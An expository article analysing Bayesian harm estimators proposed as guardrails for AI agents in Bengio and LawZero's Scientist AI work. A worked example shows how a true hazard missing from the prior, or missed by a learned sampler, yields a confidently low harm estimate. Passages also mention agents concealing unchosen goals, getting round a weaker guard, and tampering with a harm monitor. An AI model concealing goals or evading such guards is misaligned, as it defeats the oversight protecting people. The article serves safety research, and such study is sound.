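# Hypotheses missing from the prior and hypotheses missed by the sampler in Bayesian estimates of harm

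## Two ways a Bayesian harm estimator can overlook the true explanation

A Bayesian harm estimator estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It considers many rival explanations of the available data and uses Bayes' rule to weigh each one by its initial plausibility and how well it accounts for the data. It then combines what the weighted explanations predict about harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero propose using these estimators in guardrails for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. The guardrail blocks an action when the action's estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

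A Bayesian harm estimator uses only the explanations included in its calculation. If the true explanation is missing and the others predict no harm, the estimate will be low and look the same as a correct low estimate. The true explanation can be missing because the prior leaves it out or because the sampler fails to find it.

### A predictor as guardrail

The case for such a guardrail starts with how developers train agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both main training methods can leave a system with goals that nobody chose for it. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its behaviour, and staying switched on helps it get almost any reward. Training a system to imitate human text can give it human drives as well as human skills. An agent with such goals would have a reason to conceal them until it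 was strong enough to act on them.

They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so they propose one with high intelligence, few affordances and no goals of its own. They call it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants only to understand. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities.

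In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of LawZero's design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that a system without ambitions is well placed to guard AI agents that people do not fully trust. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is low enough. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way round it. They also want the estimator to spread probability over the plausible readings of the safety rule, so that the guardrail could refuse an action that is harmful on some readings and harmless on others.

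*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent version of the design. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. A learned model called the Explainer proposes which unobserved facts and causes are worth considering for a given question. The Guardrail is a Predictor used to estimate the risks of candidate outputs. The paper calls for an honest Predictor, meaning that training must not reward it for the effects of its answers on the world, and that its answers should depend only on its data and starting assumptions.

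A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. The main safety theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training yields a Predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It does not cover harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and it does not establish whether the ideal calculation, carried out perfectly, would recognise the relevant hazards. The two failures described below are honest mistakes, which can happen without any part of the system deceiving anyone.

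### Why the estimator keeps many explanations

Ordinary training methods tend to settle on a single explanation of the data. Maximum likelihood, for example, looks for a model that makes the data as probable as possible, and when several models do equally well, nothing in the method favours keeping them all. Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even unlimited observations can leave several causal explanations consistent with the data, unless every possible intervention has been tried. Two explanations that fit everything seen so far may disagree about whether the next action will kill someone. A system that has picked one more or less arbitrarily will sometimes make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

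In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a committee of wise humans. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions of harm amounts to a vote, in which the correct member may be outvoted. A more careful rule takes the highest prediction on the committee, which cannot be lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so both rules need weights, and a weighted form of the careful rule leads to the bounds on harm that Bengio and his co-authors prove. Both rules need the correct member to be on the committee, which the illustration assumes.

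### Thirty anomalies in a hundred readings

To see how the weights work, suppose a device has produced 100 readings, 30 of them anomalous, and an AI agent proposes to leave it running. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.01. There are three hypotheses, each a candidate account of how the data arise that also predicts how likely harm is. Under each hypothesis, every reading has the same chance of being anomalous, independently of the others.

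| Hypothesis | Anomaly rate | Probability of harm | Log-likelihood of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a harmless fault | 0.2 | 0.001 | −63.90 nats |
| B, a known hazard | 0.6 | 0.5 | −79.47 nats |
| C, another hazard | 0.3 | 0.9 | −61.09 nats |

C is the truth, so the real probability of harm is 0.9.

The prior is the probability that each hypothesis has before the data come in. The model class is the set of hypotheses with a prior above zero. For a Scientist AI, Bengio suggests a prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. It halves with every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down, so a hypothesis ten bits longer has a prior 1,024 times smaller. In the example, the priors are plain numbers that differ between the two cases below.

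The likelihood is the probability of the actual data if the hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis with anomaly rate $r$, the likelihood of this particular sequence of readings is

$$P(D \mid H) = r^{30}(1-r)^{70}.$$

For A this comes to about $1.8 \times 10^{-28}$. Any exact sequence of 100 readings is improbable, so the small size means little in itself. Hypotheses are compared by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data, and ratios are easier to handle as differences between logarithms. Natural logarithms give results in nats, the unit in the last column of the table. A lead of one nat means that the data are $e$, or about 2.72, times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Two nats mean a factor of about 7.4, and ten nats a factor of about 22,000.

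The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the data. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to prior times likelihood:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\,P(D \mid H')}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole model class and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The harm estimate is then the average of the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by its posterior probability:

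$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) = \sum_{H} P(H \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid H).$$

Statisticians call such an average a posterior predictive probability.

### Case one: nobody put C in the class

In the first case the people who built the estimator did not think of C. The model class contains A and B, each with a prior of 0.5. Since the priors are equal, the likelihoods decide the matter, and the lead of A over B is

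$$30 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 70 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} = -32.96 + 48.52 = 15.56 \text{ nats}.$$

The 30 anomalous readings favour B, but the 70 normal ones favour A more strongly. A leads by 15.56 nats overall, so the data are about 5.7 million times as probable under A as under B. B's posterior probability is less than two in ten million, and A has practically all the rest. The harm estimate is therefore 0.001, and the guardrail lets the device run.

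The calculation is correct, and with only two hypotheses the posterior can be computed exactly, so the error does not come from approximation. A does not fit the data well, since it predicts about 20 anomalies and 30 is two and a half standard deviations above that. But the posterior compares the hypotheses only with each other, and A comes out far more probable than B. Their posterior probabilities must add up to one, which leaves no probability for the possibility that both are wrong.

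The careful committee rule gives the same answer here. The form that Bengio and colleagues use for independent readings selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, then returns the harm predicted by that hypothesis. The product is 0.001 for A and less than one in ten million for B, so the rule selects A and returns 0.001. The rule chooses only among the hypotheses on the list, so its caution does not guard against a hazard missing from the list.

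### Case two: C is in the class and the sampler never returns it

Now suppose that the builders did think of C but considered it far-fetched. The priors are 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.02 for C. The readings are 2.82 nats more probable under C than under A, a factor of about 16.7. C started with a prior 24.5 times smaller, so it ends up about 0.68 times as probable as A. B is again negligible. The exact posterior gives C about 0.41 and A about 0.59, and the harm estimate is

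$$0.41 \times 0.9 + 0.59 \times 0.001 \approx 0.37.$$

That is far above the threshold, so the guardrail stops the action. A is still the most probable explanation, and a system that relied on it alone would have reported 0.001. When the system averages over hypotheses, one with a minority of the probability can raise the estimate well past 0.01 if it predicts a high probability of harm.

An estimator can do this sum when there are three hypotheses. The Scientist AI proposals involve hypotheses in the form of computer programs or causal theories of the world, far too many for anyone to go through one by one, so nobody can compute the denominator of Bayes' rule exactly. The usual way out is an approximate sampler. This is a procedure that draws hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_N$, ideally with frequencies equal to their posterior probabilities. The estimator then takes a plain average over the draws:

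$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{harm} \mid H_i).$$

A perfect sampler that made 1,000 draws in the example would return C about 406 times, and the average would land close to 0.37.

Older samplers, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, move step by step from one hypothesis to the next and start over for every question. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues judge that these methods can be very slow and inaccurate for their purpose. They prefer an amortized sampler, a neural network that does most of the computation for inference once, during training, and then answers quickly. Their main candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step and learns to produce it with probability proportional to a given score, such as prior times likelihood. They also caution that researchers had tried amortized samplers only on theories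 confined to one domain and short enough for a fairly small network to write out.

In the 2026 design, the Explainer is also an amortized model. It proposes small sets of relevant statements rather than drawing complete theories of the world. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average over several sets. If the Explainer never proposes a relevant cause, that cause cannot enter the average explicitly, although the Predictor can also answer a question directly, without the Explainer.

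Suppose the network in the example never learned to produce C. Its draws are all A, apart from a very rare B, and the average is 0.001. If the draws were independent and followed the exact posterior, the chance that 20 of them would all miss C would be about 3 in 100,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The network is sampling from a different distribution, in which C has almost no probability, and more draws will keep returning A.

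Bengio's post describes three kinds of error such a network can make. It can miss modes, which are regions of hypotheses with high posterior probability, separated from one another by less probable hypotheses. Case two is a small example of this error. The network can also produce spurious modes, treating poor hypotheses as good ones, or it can find the right hypotheses but get their probabilities slightly wrong. Bengio regards missing modes as the serious danger because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm, while a spurious mode will mostly lead it to refuse safe actions.

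Each of these errors makes the network differ from the exact posterior, but in case one the two match. The post addresses case one earlier. Bengio is confident that the hypotheses include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive, because he places no limit on their size and form. The list of network errors depends on this assumption. If he is wrong, a network could have none of these errors and still report 0.001.

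In both cases, the real probability of harm is 0.9 but the estimate is 0.001, so the guardrail lets the device run. Looking at the draws would not help distinguish the two cases, because the draws consist almost entirely of A in both.

The true hypothesis may be missing from the prior, in which case even exact inference cannot find it. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis in the model class matches the process that produced the data. The true hypothesis may also have posterior probability but never be produced by the sampler in practice. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the posterior can be wrong under misspecification and that limited compute restricts how closely the Predictor approximates it. A developer who discovers that a guardrail approved a harmful action therefore has to find out which of the two happened and what would repair it.

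## Why a better sampler cannot supply a missing hypothesis

A developer who suspects that a harm estimator leaves out a hypothesis can train the sampler for longer, enlarge its network or switch to a slower and more accurate method. All of these bring the sampler's output closer to the exact posterior. That helps in case two, where the exact posterior gives a harm estimate of 0.37. In case one the exact posterior gives 0.001, so even a perfect sampler would give 0.001.

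### Splitting the error

Let $h^*$ be the true probability of harm and $\hat h$ the sampler's estimate. Two more numbers connect them. The exact posterior's estimate from the readings at hand is $h_n$. The estimate that exact inference would settle on, if readings from the same process kept arriving for ever, is $h_\infty$. Then

$$h^* - \hat h = \underbrace{(h^* - h_\infty)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(h_\infty - h_n)}_{\text{data error}} + \underbrace{(h_n - \hat h)}_{\text{sampler error}}.$$

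A positive total means the estimator understates harm. The sampler's estimate appears only in the sampler error, so changing the sampler cannot alter the other two terms.

Learning theory divides error in a similar way. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the effects of approximate optimization to an older trade-off between approximation and estimation. Kakade, in the lecture slides *Optimization for Big data*, traces approximation error to the choice of hypothesis class, estimation error to the limited sample, and optimization error to the amount of computation needed to find exact minimizers. These correspond to model, data and sampler error, respectively.

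For the device, the split comes out as follows. The rows with 1,000 readings assume 300 anomalies and the same sampler as before.

| Situation | Model error | Data error | Sampler error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one, 100 readings | 0.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.899 |
| Case one, 1,000 readings | 0.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.899 |
| Case two, 100 readings | 0.000 | 0.534 | 0.365 | 0.899 |
| Case two, 1,000 readings | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.899 | 0.899 |

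In case two, the extra readings remove the data error, but the total error stays the same. The exact answer has risen from 0.37 to 0.90 while the sampler's estimate is still 0.001, so the sampler error has increased by the amount of data error removed.

The sampler error has a simple upper limit. Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance, which Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, define as half the integral of the absolute difference. For a list of hypotheses this becomes

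$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_H \left|P(H \mid D) - Q(H)\right|,$$

where $Q(H)$ is the long-run share of the sampler's draws that are $H$. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It equals the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The sampler error is

$$h_n - \hat h = \sum_H \left[P(H \mid D) - Q(H)\right] P(\text{harm} \mid H).$$

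Both distributions add up to one, so the positive differences in the brackets sum to the total variation distance and the negative ones to minus that distance. The harm probabilities that multiply them lie between 0 and 1. Hence

$$|h_n - \hat h| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

In case two the sampler has 0.406 of the probability on A that belongs on C, so the distance is 0.406, and the sampler error of 0.365 falls within it. In case one the distance is zero. (These figures leave out the noise from a finite number of draws. With 1,000 draws from the exact posterior in case two, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.014.)

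The bound holds for the average but not for the careful committee rule, which picks a single hypothesis and can change its pick after a small shift in probability. In case two, that rule would return 0.9 from the exact posterior and 0.001 from the sampler.

### A prior of zero stays zero

If a hypothesis has a prior of zero, its prior times its likelihood is also zero, however well it fits the data. C leads A by 2.82 nats after 100 readings and by about 28 after 1,000, but in case one neither lead raises C's posterior above zero.

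Enough readings can make up for almost any prior except zero, because the likelihood ratio between C and A tends to grow exponentially with the number of readings. Suppose the builders had given C a very small prior and split the rest evenly between A and B. After 100 readings, exact inference would put the harm estimate above the threshold of 0.01 as long as C's prior was more than about 0.0003. After 1,000 readings, a prior of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ would be enough. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, C's description could then be about 47 bits longer than A's and the device would still stop.

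The same condition appears in general theorems. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, assume that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the best available parameter value. They call this assumption necessary because the posterior cannot centre on a value outside the prior's support, the region where the prior is positive.

In case one, a GFlowNet's target for C is zero, so a perfectly trained network would never produce it. An imperfectly trained one might produce C by mistake. If 5% of its draws were C and the rest A, the harm estimate would be 0.046 and the guardrail would stop the device. But those draws are errors under the training objective, so further training would remove them and bring the estimate back to 0.001.

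LawZero's 2026 design has the same property. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor's answers equal those of the posterior, so perfect training would also reproduce the posterior's mistakes. They deal with missing hypotheses by assuming that the class of causal models contains at least one correct model and giving every model in the class a positive prior.

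A more inventive generator, such as a language model told to brainstorm hazards, might well propose C. If the estimator then scores C with the old prior, C gets probability zero and drops out again. If the developers give C a positive prior, they enlarge the hypothesis class, which changes the model and lowers the probabilities of A and B. With a prior of 0.02 for C, the class and prior become those of case two, and the exact estimate jumps from 0.001 to 0.37. The jump comes from the new prior, even if the same network both proposes C and does the sampling.

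The estimate also depends on the size of that prior. With a prior of 0.0001 for C, the estimate from 100 readings would be only 0.004 and the device would keep running. Someone has to choose this prior, probably after seeing the readings that prompted the search for new hypotheses.

The Explainer selects only statements that the ideal posterior already covers, so it does not enlarge the hypothesis class. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a device for computational efficiency, not as an independent source of truth. A better Explainer can reduce the sampler error but does not change the model error.

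### What compute, data and new hypotheses can repair

The table gives the harm estimate after each kind of help. "Compute" means enough computation to obtain the exact posterior. Case one already uses exact inference.

| Help | C missing from the prior | C missed by the sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Compute | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Data: 1,000 readings in place of 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
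| New hypothesis: C enters with a prior of 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.001 (C is already in the class) |
| The repair that worked, plus 1,000 readings | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If C is not in the class, the extra 900 readings change nothing. Once C is added, exact inference on all 1,000 readings makes it about 70 billion times as probable as A. A harm estimator with a learned sampler could both lack C in its class and have a sampler that misses it. Adding C to the class would then turn case one into case two, and the developers would still have to get the sampler to produce C.

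Wang and Blei compared model error with approximation error for variational Bayes, a method that replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, usually one that treats the unknown quantities as independent. The model error is the total variation distance between the exact posterior's predictions and the truth, and the approximation error is the total variation distance between the variational predictions and the exact ones. They proved that if the model is wrong, then under certain conditions the approximation error becomes negligible compared with the model error as data accumulate.

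In the proof, the exact posterior concentrates, with enough data, on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (the smallest expected loss of log-likelihood per observation). The simpler family can represent a single point, so the variational posterior concentrates on the same value. The approximation error therefore vanishes, but the model error remains because that value is still not the truth.

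They checked this in two simulations. In one, they generated counts from a negative binomial model and fitted a Poisson model, which allows too little variation. In the other, they generated documents from 15 topics and fitted a model with 10. They ran variational Bayes alongside Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampler that aims at the exact posterior. As the data grew, the two methods came similarly close to the same wrong limit and predicted test data about equally well. In the document simulation, this was already true at 200 documents. Because the slower sampler's extra accuracy made almost no difference, they advise putting effort into finding the right model before correcting the approximation.

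That advice would be a mistake in case two. The theorem assumes that the optimizer finds the best approximation in the family. In practice, optimizers often get stuck in local optima, a problem Wang and Blei leave to later research. A network that never learned to produce C has not found the best approximation, and its error grows from 0.365 to 0.899 as the amount of data increases.

*Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) reviews a method for models that cannot reproduce certain summary statistics of the real data at any parameter setting. The method adds an adjustment parameter for each statistic, with a prior that favours values near zero but allows large ones, so the adjustments can account for the mismatch. If an adjustment's posterior departs from its prior, the analyst learns that the original model could not match that statistic.

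This would only partly fix a harm estimator, because the new hypothesis has to predict the harm correctly as well as the readings. An adjustment that let A's anomaly rate drift from 0.2 to 0.3 would fit the readings as well as C does, but it would still give harm a probability of 0.001.

### A worse sampler can give a better answer

Model error and sampler error can have opposite signs, so they can cancel. The network that found C by chance had a sampler error of −0.045, which offset a little of the model error of 0.899. An estimator can therefore be more accurate with a poor sampler than with exact inference.

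Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, give a much less accidental example. They generated 100 data points from an even mixture of two Cauchy distributions centred at 10 and −10, each with a single peak and heavy tails, and fitted a model with only one centre. The exact posterior put nearly all its probability on the centre near 10, and so described only half the data. Separate runs of a Markov chain sampler can get stuck at either centre, which normally counts as a failure. Yao and colleagues kept the stuck runs and chose weights that made the combination predict left-out data as well as possible, a method called stacking. The run near 10 got a weight of 0.52, and the combination described both halves of the data. They also proved that stacking keeps its advantage over the exact posterior even with unlimited data, provided the posterior has two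 separate peaks.

Stacking would help the device in case one. A blend of 75% A and 25% B predicts an anomaly rate of $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, exactly the observed rate, so stacking would produce those weights. The harm estimate would be 0.126, and the guardrail would stop the device. That estimate has a sampler error of −0.125 relative to the exact posterior.

The rescue depends on B being harmful, though. Had B been another harmless fault with the same anomaly rate of 0.6, the blend would have fitted the readings just as well and given an estimate of 0.001. The blend is also in effect a new hypothesis, on which each reading comes from A with probability 0.75 and from B with probability 0.25, a process that neither A nor B describes. Stacking can build new explanations from existing ones, but only if the existing ones are suitable. When Yao and colleagues fitted a single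 normal distribution to data from two normals centred at 5 and −5, the posterior had one peak, near 5/3, so there were no separate modes to combine.

Zhang and Gao also construct examples in which an approximate posterior approaches the truth faster than the exact one, because the restrictions on the approximating family happen to help. Good harm estimates are therefore weak evidence that a sampler is close to the posterior. If a sampler's errors were offsetting an error in the model, improving the sampler may make the estimates worse.

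### Too few readings

Some errors come from limited data rather than from a missing hypothesis or a poor sampler. The data error of 0.534 in case two arises because 100 readings are too few to overcome C's low prior. Zhang and Gao similarly split their bound on the error of an approximate posterior into the rate at which the exact posterior approaches the truth and the error added by the approximation. One of their conditions is that the prior puts enough probability near the truth.

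Scarce data can also hide a model error. Suppose that in case one the device had produced only 10 readings, 3 of them anomalous. A would lead B by 1.56 nats, and B would have a posterior probability of 0.17. The harm estimate would be 0.088, so the guardrail would stop the device. Another 90 readings at the same rate would lower the estimate to 0.001, and the guardrail would let the device run, so collecting more data makes the decision worse here.

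### When trouble in computing points to the model

The split separates the model from the sampler, but experienced statisticians often treat trouble with the sampler as a sign of trouble with the model. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls this the folk theorem. In his blog post *The folk theorem of statistical computing* (2008), he wrote from experience that when you have computational problems, there is often a problem with your model.

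A later post on his blog, *A little story of the Folk Theorem of Statistical Computing* (2016), gives a clear example. Two colleagues fitted a simple regression for count data, and after 2,000 iterations the sampler was nowhere near converging. They found that they had left out the constant term. Every hypothesis in their class therefore fixed that constant at zero, and running the sampler longer would not have changed this.

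Gelman's advice is consistent with the distinction between hypotheses missing from the prior and hypotheses missed by the sampler. In *When MCMC fails* (2021), he argues against running a poorly performing sampler for longer as a first response, since that usually just postpones debugging the model. *The fail fast principle in statistical computing* (2024) recommends starting from the fit of a simpler model and working out what has gone wrong.

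The folk theorem is only a rule of thumb. The 2021 post lists several causes of trouble other than the model's assumptions, such as coding bugs and parameters on very different scales. A sampler can also get stuck when the model is correct. Yao and colleagues fitted a model that contained the true process to 30 data points, and four of their eight chains got stuck at a spurious mode.

Computation can run smoothly even when the model is unsound, as it does in case one. When separate Markov chains settle in different places, their disagreement gives some warning, but a learned sampler that returns A on every draw shows no such disagreement.

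A wrong model can also make a learned sampler less accurate, because the real data may be unlike any of the sampler's training data. Omitting one hypothesis from the prior can then cause both a model error and a sampler error, and retraining the sampler would remove only the sampler error.

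## What published bounds on harm assume about the prior and the sampler

In their 2024 paper on the Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds on harm for two rules. The careful committee rule selects the theory (their word for a hypothesis) with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, its answer is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The second rule takes the highest prediction among all sufficiently credible theories, and they prove a stronger result for it. Both proofs assume that the true theory has a positive prior and that the rules use the exact posterior. Case one violates the first assumption, while case two meets it but violates the second because the guardrail uses a sampler that differs from the exact posterior.

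### The bound for independent readings

The first result covers independent readings from a single unchanging process. The class of theories may be infinite but must be countable, and no two theories may give the data the same probabilities. If the true theory has a positive prior, its posterior probability tends to 1 as readings accumulate, and it is the most probable theory from some number of readings $N$ onwards.

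The proof uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob showed that if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to the truth, except perhaps for a set of theories whose total prior probability is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence if the true theory has a positive prior probability, but does not guarantee it if that probability is zero.

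The harm bound follows in two lines. Write $p$ for a theory's posterior probability, $h$ for the harm it predicts, $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $\tilde\tau$ for the theory that the rule selects. The rule picks the largest product, and after $N$ readings the truth has the largest posterior:

$$p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*), \qquad p(\tau^*) \ge p(\tilde\tau).$$

Both can hold only if $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the rule's answer is at least the true probability of harm.

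The result does not give the value of $N$, and a developer who does not know which hypothesis is true cannot tell whether $N$ has passed. For the device with priors of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, C starts 3.2 nats behind A and gains about 0.028 nats per reading, so it needs about 114 readings to catch up. At 100 readings the proof does not apply yet, although the rule already returns the correct 0.9. With 10 readings, 3 of them anomalous, the rule selects B and returns 0.5, which is too low.

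Bengio and colleagues also consider what happens when the true theory is outside the class. The posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In case one, that theory is A. The argument for the harm bound still holds with A in place of the truth, but it then guarantees only that the rule's answer is at least 0.001.

If several theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one of them. The paper's example amounts to tossing a fair coin when the class contains only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The log of their posterior ratio follows a random walk with no drift, so the posterior swings between near certainty in each theory infinitely often. If only one theory predicted harm, the harm estimate would swing as well.

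### Why the exact posterior rarely loses the truth

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The second result does not assume independence, and it also allows theories that cannot be distinguished using the data. Its proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability.

For C, with a prior of 0.02, the inverse starts at 50. Before the first reading, the estimator's probability of an anomaly is

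$$0.49 \times 0.2 + 0.49 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.398,$$

while the true probability is 0.3. An anomaly would raise the inverse to $50 \times 0.398/0.3 \approx 66.3$. A normal reading would lower it to $50 \times 0.602/0.7 = 43$. Weighted by their true probabilities, the two outcomes average exactly 50.

At every step, the new reading $z$ multiplies the inverse by $m(z)/p^*(z)$, where $m(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the estimator's weighted average of theories and $p^*(z)$ is its probability under the true theory. This factor's expected value is the sum of $m(z)$ over the readings that the true theory allows, which is at most 1. So the inverse never rises on average, whatever the readings have been so far. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

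By Ville's inequality, if such a process is never negative and starts at $w$, the probability that it ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most $w/\lambda$. For C, the inverse starts at 50, so the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.05. C's posterior therefore stays above 0.001 with probability at least 0.95, however long the device runs. In general, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the truth's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at least $1-\delta$. The paper includes an example that comes arbitrarily close to this limit, so no better general limit exists.

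If the prior is zero, the inverse is infinite from the start and the argument fails. The argument also requires exact updating by Bayes' rule, because the cancellation that keeps the average from rising happens only with exact updates. A learned sampler's share of draws for C does not come from such updates, so the limit does not apply to it.

### The set of credible theories

The second rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Writing $i_n$ for the theory in place $n$, the set is

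$$I^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i_n : P(i_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D) \,\Big\}.$$

The harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound is no lower than the true probability of harm, at every moment and for every action. This is because, with that probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, and so stays above $\alpha$. Since the combined posterior in the test is never more than 1, the true theory stays in the set.

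If $\delta = 0.05$ and C has a prior of 0.02, $\alpha$ must be below 0.001. This example uses 0.0009. After 100 readings, exact inference keeps A and C in the set and excludes B, so the bound is 0.9, which is exactly right.

In case one, the same $\alpha$ keeps only A, and the bound is 0.001. The theorem does not apply, because $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.05 times the prior of the truth, and that prior is 0. The developers would not notice, because they do not know what the truth is. They could lower $\alpha$ enough to admit B, which would raise the bound to 0.5, but after 1,000 readings B's posterior would be around $10^{-68}$ and B would drop out again.

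*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the theorem, objects that checking this condition would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which a harm bound was meant to make unnecessary. The objection is fair when the aim is to confirm the condition, but showing that the condition fails can be easier. In the device example, 30 anomalies are suspiciously many for A and far too few for B.

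In case two the condition holds because C has its prior of 0.02, and the theorem correctly describes the set containing A and C. But the guardrail builds its set from the sampler's draws, which are all A except for a very rare B, so it again reports 0.001.

The bound requires less of a sampler than the average does. The membership test only compares posteriors, so the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels. If the estimator can compute prior times likelihood for any given theory, it can score every theory the sampler has drawn and ignore how often each was drawn. Missing a rival theory can only make the test easier for the theories the sampler found. One draw of theory C in a million would therefore raise the bound to 0.9 but add less than a millionth to the average. The sampler can get the frequencies badly wrong, as long as it finds the true theory or another credible theory that predicts at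 least as much harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set of all credible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Even a perfect sampler would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of producing a theory whose posterior is 0.001. If the prior halves with every bit of description, a true theory with a prior of $2^{-50}$ requires an $\alpha$ below about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. A perfect sampler would then need about $7 \times 10^{16}$ draws for the same chance of producing a theory with a posterior that small.

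The paper also gives a weaker bound that does not use the set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by $\delta$ times the truth's prior. For the device with exact inference, it is $0.365/0.001 = 365$, which is useless as a limit on a probability. With the faulty sampler it is about 1, so the guardrail would stop the device after all. But it would also stop any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm under the leading theory.

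Keeping a whole set of theories matters most when no amount of data will distinguish two of them. Bengio and colleagues describe one theory in which the harm variable records whether harm has occurred, and another in which it records whether a monitoring process has reported harm. While the monitor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. With a small enough $\alpha$, the set very probably contains both until the monitor first fails. If tampering with the monitor is harm under the first theory, the guardrail could then block an action that does so. A learned sampler would have to find both theories to provide this protection.

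### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the rules in a small simulation of a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 actions, or arms. Each arm has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. Another list of the same kind, $v^*$, is hidden. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and $v^*$ both have a one, and each reward includes normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. An episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if a reward exceeds a set limit and the bandit explodes. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

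There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists, and the agent starts with equal probability on each. A guardrail removes every action whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold, and the episode ends if no action is left. The researchers compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True probability of harm | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
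| Posterior average | Average over all 1,024 theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Careful committee rule | Harm predicted by the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the credible set with a low $\alpha$ |
| Credible set | Highest prediction in the set | Rejects almost everything when $\alpha$ is near 0 and hardly anything when $\alpha$ is near 1 |

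Under the cheating guardrail with a threshold of 0.1, agents die because they take risks repeatedly. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of dying. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the credible set performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the posterior average.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened. For larger $\alpha$, the credible set's bound was at or above the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem requires. That requirement is weak, because each list has a prior of 1/1,024 and the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds that. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low, so the successes came mostly from less dangerous actions.

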